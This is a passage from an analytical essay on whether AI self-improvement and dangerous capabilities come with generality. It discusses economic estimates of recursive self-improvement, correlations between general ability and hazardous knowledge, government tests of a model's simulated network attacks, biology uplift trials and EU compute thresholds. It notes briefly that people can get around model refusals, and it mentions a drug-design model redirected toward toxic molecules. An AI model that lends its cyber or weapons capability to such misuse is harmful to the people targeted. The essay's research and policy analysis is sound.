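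Thorstad argues that Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is a single example. Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped design the first computers, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when there were plenty of easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many generations. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

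### Replies to Thorstad

Both criticisms succeed against the example. Chalmers can avoid the second by defining G as the ability to design AI systems, but he then needs evidence that this ability keeps increasing itself.

*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) replies to critics such as Thorstad by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. A talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but considers a short burst of self-improvement credible and relevant to safety. The reply to Thorstad is reasonable, because a tenfold improvement that then levelled off would fall short of the hypothesis he attacks but still leave people with a very unfamiliar kind of machine.

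Diminishing returns don't settle the question either, as Thorstad acknowledges. Suppose each doubling of AI algorithms' efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. A fixed team of people would make slower and slower progress. But if each doubling also produced AI systems that more than doubled the total research effort, progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

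People also disagree about how much effort those systems would add. A reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* objected that a second copy of an AI system is not like a second researcher, because it brings no new ideas or background. One of its authors replied that copies of a talented engineer, Ava, could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that hired more people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader thought that a few copies would help, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

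### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating with the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power held fixed. Their condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%
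- the response of research effort to more capable AI
- the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms.

An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first number at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and find that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by more than 1%, so each full point must raise it by more than about 15%.

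The ECI's arbitrary units are not a problem here. If Epoch AI doubled every score, each point would add half as much research effort, but the same gain in efficiency would bring twice as many points. The index only has to track the abilities that matter for AI research.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% for each of the 16 points, which is below the threshold. In the series above, k would be about 0.56.

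They emphasise that this calculation is rough. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption at a time is replaced with another estimate they cite.

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Their own figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, instead of 3 times | 7% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, instead of 4 times | 15% | 4% |
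| AI speeds up only human labour, which is a third of research spending | 15% | 3% |

The second row would put the industry past the threshold, though faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. The last two rows are probably more accurate than the first, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and because faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to run. All four rows are averages over more than a year, so the current figure is higher if most of the speed-up came from the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening. They conclude that it is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they do not rule one out in the near future.

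Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only up to a level set by the size of the computer. Capability would then stop rising until somebody built more data centres, even if AI researchers kept inventing better algorithms.

Most of the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The code and computing figures show heavy use, but a company can produce more code and use more computing time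 without making more discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These estimates are also self-reported, though they come from more than one company's staff.

Cunningham and colleagues report that AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but often fails at complex debugging. Optimisation problems offer a number to improve and quick feedback, so success at them may not carry over to deciding which experiments are worth running.

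A doubling of the pace of progress would not show that the feedback sustains itself. If people keep making discoveries at a steady rate and k is 0.5, the pace will eventually level off at double what it would be without feedback. To find out whether k is above 1, the companies would have to measure how much each new model adds to research compared with the last. They would also have to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, which Cunningham and colleagues ask them to do.

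### A system that is good only at AI research

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for algorithms to keep improving at an accelerating rate includes only the narrow abilities. A system that was superb at AI research but useless at medicine or negotiation could therefore meet the condition, while a much more general system that contributed little to AI research would not.

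There is a limit to how narrow such a system could be. A program might only speed up the basic calculations that run on computer chips. If those calculations already run at half their maximum efficiency, the program can double their speed but do no more. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. To keep improving, a system has to work on whatever is limiting progress, which might be data quality at one time and experiment design at another. Sustained self-improvement therefore probably requires some generality within AI research. Whether that brings competence at other work depends on how similar the abilities are, as it did for AlphaGo.

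Broad abilities could still come later. Chalmers points out that G need not bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems with H. An AI researcher that knew no chemistry might design a learner that picked up chemistry quickly. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover how to learn from few examples and keep learning after its release. But they think a near-term acceleration would more likely stay within work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, because other fields may depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply.

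In response to Rao's second demand, self-improvement offers a threshold in the strength of a feedback loop. Generality might be one result of that loop rather than its cause. Someone who fears self-improving AI can therefore give up the claim that general intelligence is a single quantity, but they still have to show that progress in AI research would produce the particular abilities they fear.

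## Whether dangerous capability arrives with generality

Many people who fear general AI accept the coupling claim, which holds that a system general enough to be very useful is only a small step from being able to do serious harm. Defenders of the claim object to proposals for an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. They argue that an AI able to keep a hospital's computers running has to understand how they fail, and that much of this knowledge would also help an attacker. Its designers would have to add a safeguard against that use, and the safeguard could fail.

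People who deny that dangerous capability arrives with generality regard harmful abilities as separate skills, each with its own bottlenecks. Attacking a well-defended network requires avoiding detection, and making a weapon requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill. A system could be good at almost everything and still fail because it lacked one of these.

How close two abilities are depends partly on the subproblems they share. Skill at repairing software brings skill at attacking it, for example, because both begin with finding the flaw. But a narrow program that only looks for flaws also helps with both, so this overlap isn't evidence that danger comes with breadth. Rao's second demand is met only if a system's harmful abilities grow because it can do or learn a wider range of tasks.

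### General scores and hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a correlation between general capability and dangerous knowledge across 26 chat models. They took each model's general score from the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This component accounted for about 71% of the variance. They compared the general scores with the models' results on a benchmark of knowledge that could help somebody make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyber attacks.

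| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cyber | 0.86 | 0.86 |

(Ren and colleagues report these figures as negative, because they count less hazardous knowledge as a better score.)

These correlations are high. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, the two main American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. The 12 ordinary benchmarks must typically correlate with the general score at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. Hazardous knowledge therefore rose with general ability about as closely as knowledge of ordinary subjects did.

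The models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than 70 billion, so differences in size probably account for part of the correlation. The benchmark also measures knowledge, which a model can gain from training on more text, and making a weapon takes much more than knowing facts about it. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The link is much weaker for what a model is inclined to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination to use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their safety and their LMArena ratings, which come from users' votes. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models released over 41 months, with separate measures for their knowledge of chemical and biological hazards, their resistance to misuse, and how harmful their answers are when they comply. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in their resistance.

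A general score is therefore a better guide to what a model could do than to what a customer could get it to do. Ability matters more for the coupling claim, since people can sometimes get around a model's refusals. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting prompts designed to do this.

### How Claude Mythos Preview acquired its cyber skills

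In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software. It explained that it had seen capabilities in the model that could reshape cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), the company had not explicitly trained the model in these skills, and described them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

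This is a concrete example of coupling, reported by the people who trained the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which the quotation doesn't establish. Training on a large amount of public code presumably exposes a model to many descriptions of security flaws and their repairs, even if nobody sets out to teach it hacking.

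The improvements Anthropic lists are also fairly close to hacking, which is largely reading and writing code. They don't show that a model would become a better hacker by getting better at law or medicine. A developer could test this by giving one copy of a model extra training on code and another copy the same amount of training on other subjects, then comparing their cyber skills.

Hacking involves more than one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a software flaw from working out how to exploit it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

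The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

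An attacker needs to be able to find flaws and exploit them. If AI systems could already find flaws, a jump in their ability to exploit them could be enough to make the systems suddenly more dangerous. That jump may or may not depend on a gain in generality.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Independent tests confirm that Mythos Preview has considerable cyber skills. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave the model puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag" (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, 73% of the time.

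The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete an attack on a second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

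An attack with many steps is like the trip booking described earlier, because a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need 96.3% reliability per step to succeed 3 times in 10, and 98.4% to succeed 6 times in 10. The improvement from 3 to 6 could also be chance, since there were only ten attempts with each version.

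In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. For comparison, the institute used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks more widely.

If dangerous capability is coupled to generality, the two should improve at similar rates, but this match is only weak evidence that they are coupled. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and two abilities can improve at the same pace for different reasons. The institute's tasks are also too easy for the newest models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

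The model started with access to the simulated networks, which had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize it for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests did not measure whether the model could avoid detection, which is the kind of separate bottleneck that critics of coupling have in mind.

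Models can also be stronger in one part of hacking than in another. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. On the long simulated attacks, it was only about as good as the older Claude Opus 4.5.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology seems to offer better evidence against coupling, because models that do well on written tests have been much less helpful in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted biology problems on a computer, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with language models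 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the stages of producing a virus.

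Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of those with models and 55% of those without them succeeded, a difference that was just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial can't rule out a useful amount of help from language models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

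One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that people cannot learn from text. If so, a more general model would not help a novice much. Another explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, which better models might avoid.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen the right materials, but only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

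This weakens the case for a separate bottleneck, because some of the failures came from errors that better general models tend to correct. It doesn't remove the bottleneck, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those who used the wrong materials might also have failed with the right ones. A new trial with newer models would show how much difference better advice makes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and warns that good benchmark scores do not establish that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish.

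### Danger levels reached at different dates

AI companies' classifications also suggest that different dangerous capabilities arrive separately. OpenAI first treated a model as reaching its "High" level in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next.

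These classifications are evidence against a single point at which a system becomes dangerous in every way. They are weaker evidence against coupling, the idea that dangerous capabilities rise together. Suppose one general ability drives both biology and cyber skills, and a company sets the danger level at a general ability of 50 for biology and 60 for cyber. As general ability rises from 45 to 65, the company's models will pass the two levels on different dates, even though only one ability has changed.

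Better evidence against coupling would be two models with the same general score, one more dangerous in biology and the other in cyber. GLM-5.2's uneven results within cyber are a mild example of this.

The levels reflect the companies' judgment as well as the models' abilities. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. But a company can fail to rule out an ability without having found it. If a model gets nearly full marks on every test a company has, the company may have to raise the level simply because it has no harder test. Companies may also want to avoid a classification that delays a release, or welcome one that makes their model sound powerful. The dates are therefore good evidence of when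 companies became worried, but weaker evidence than the institute's tests of what the models can do.

Dangerous abilities may also appear without any change in a model's general ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models suddenly became better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. A new way of using an existing model might similarly reveal a harmful ability that earlier tests missed.

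### Danger without generality

A system can also be dangerous without being general. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how researchers redirected a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules. The model proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents. The researchers published the result as a warning, withheld the operational details and made none of the molecules.

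This model could not hold a conversation or plan a project. It did only one part of the work a weapon would require, and people would have had to do the rest. A more general system might do several parts, which is the best reason to expect breadth to increase danger. But a narrow model and a skilled person together might be more dangerous than a general model that is mediocre at every part.

### Separate levels for separate dangers

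AI developers' safety frameworks generally set thresholds for particular dangers instead of one threshold for generality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose biology threshold is met if a model can help someone with only introductory experience develop a biological weapon, or help design new and much more harmful ones. Its cyber threshold is met if a model can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. The developer starts with inexpensive benchmarks and may then run deeper tests, such as safe laboratory trials that compare people with and without a model's help.

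These thresholds measure how much a model would add to someone's ability to do a specific kind of harm. Developers have a practical reason to separate them, because different dangers need different safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions won't stop a cyberattack, for example. A company can also restrict one ability while selling the rest. Anthropic now offers security teams three levels of access to its most capable models, depending on the kind of work they do.

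The approach may leave a harmful ability untested if nobody thought to list it in advance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* observes that experts are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than wholly new skills, so a threshold defined by how much a model helps novices could miss one that mainly makes experts more dangerous. Results can also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's findings changed noticeably between two versions of Mythos Preview only weeks apart.

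### The EU's thresholds for computing power

The European Union's AI Act uses generality as a legal test. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, requires the model to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that nobody has defined "significant generality".

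The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore use a substitute that is easier to measure. They presume a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that 10²³ is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter safety requirements.

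Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion would reach it after 1.7 trillion. Developers can do this calculation before training, which makes the threshold easy to apply. The threshold also had some empirical support, since Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 between training computation and hazardous knowledge.

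The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that the earlier draft treated computing power as a proxy for both generality and capability. A developer could use the same computation to make a model broader or to make it better at one job, so the amount of computation can't separate the two. The Commission therefore allows exceptions. According to Freshfields, a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images is not general-purpose even if it passes the threshold, while a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general enough. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold and another 126 that might be.

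A fixed threshold for training computation also becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, and a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, training an equally capable model in four years will take about 1.2 × 10²³, far below the threshold for systemic risk. The training total also excludes computation used to run the model, but the AI Security Institute found that models got further in its simulated attacks when they could use more tokens.

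Small specialised models are another gap. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively lightweight biology model can have significant abilities if its developers train it on the right data. Such a model may never come near either threshold, and it could be too narrow for the rules on general-purpose models to apply anyway, although other laws may.

The same problem arises when a company modifies somebody else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Much less training might be enough to add a harmful skill.

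The EU can change these rules. Orrick expects the guidelines to evolve with the technology, and Mayer Brown (2026) reports that amendments meant to simplify the Act began to apply in July 2026. But the Commission would have to revise its thresholds repeatedly to keep them at the same level of ability, and computing power still wouldn't measure danger directly.

### Contracts that depend on AGI

Some terms of OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, one of its largest investors, have depended on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's research if a panel of independent experts verified that it had. The Information reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement had defined AGI as AI systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

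A profit target measures commercial success. Accountants can check it, and it suits investors who want a return before their rights expire. But a company could reach it by selling a narrow product that many people want, and a more general system might never make money.

An expert panel could consider generality itself, but its members would first have to agree on what AGI means, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Even a correct verdict would determine only who gets the money and the technology. An AI system that became very dangerous in one field without being general would not trigger these terms.
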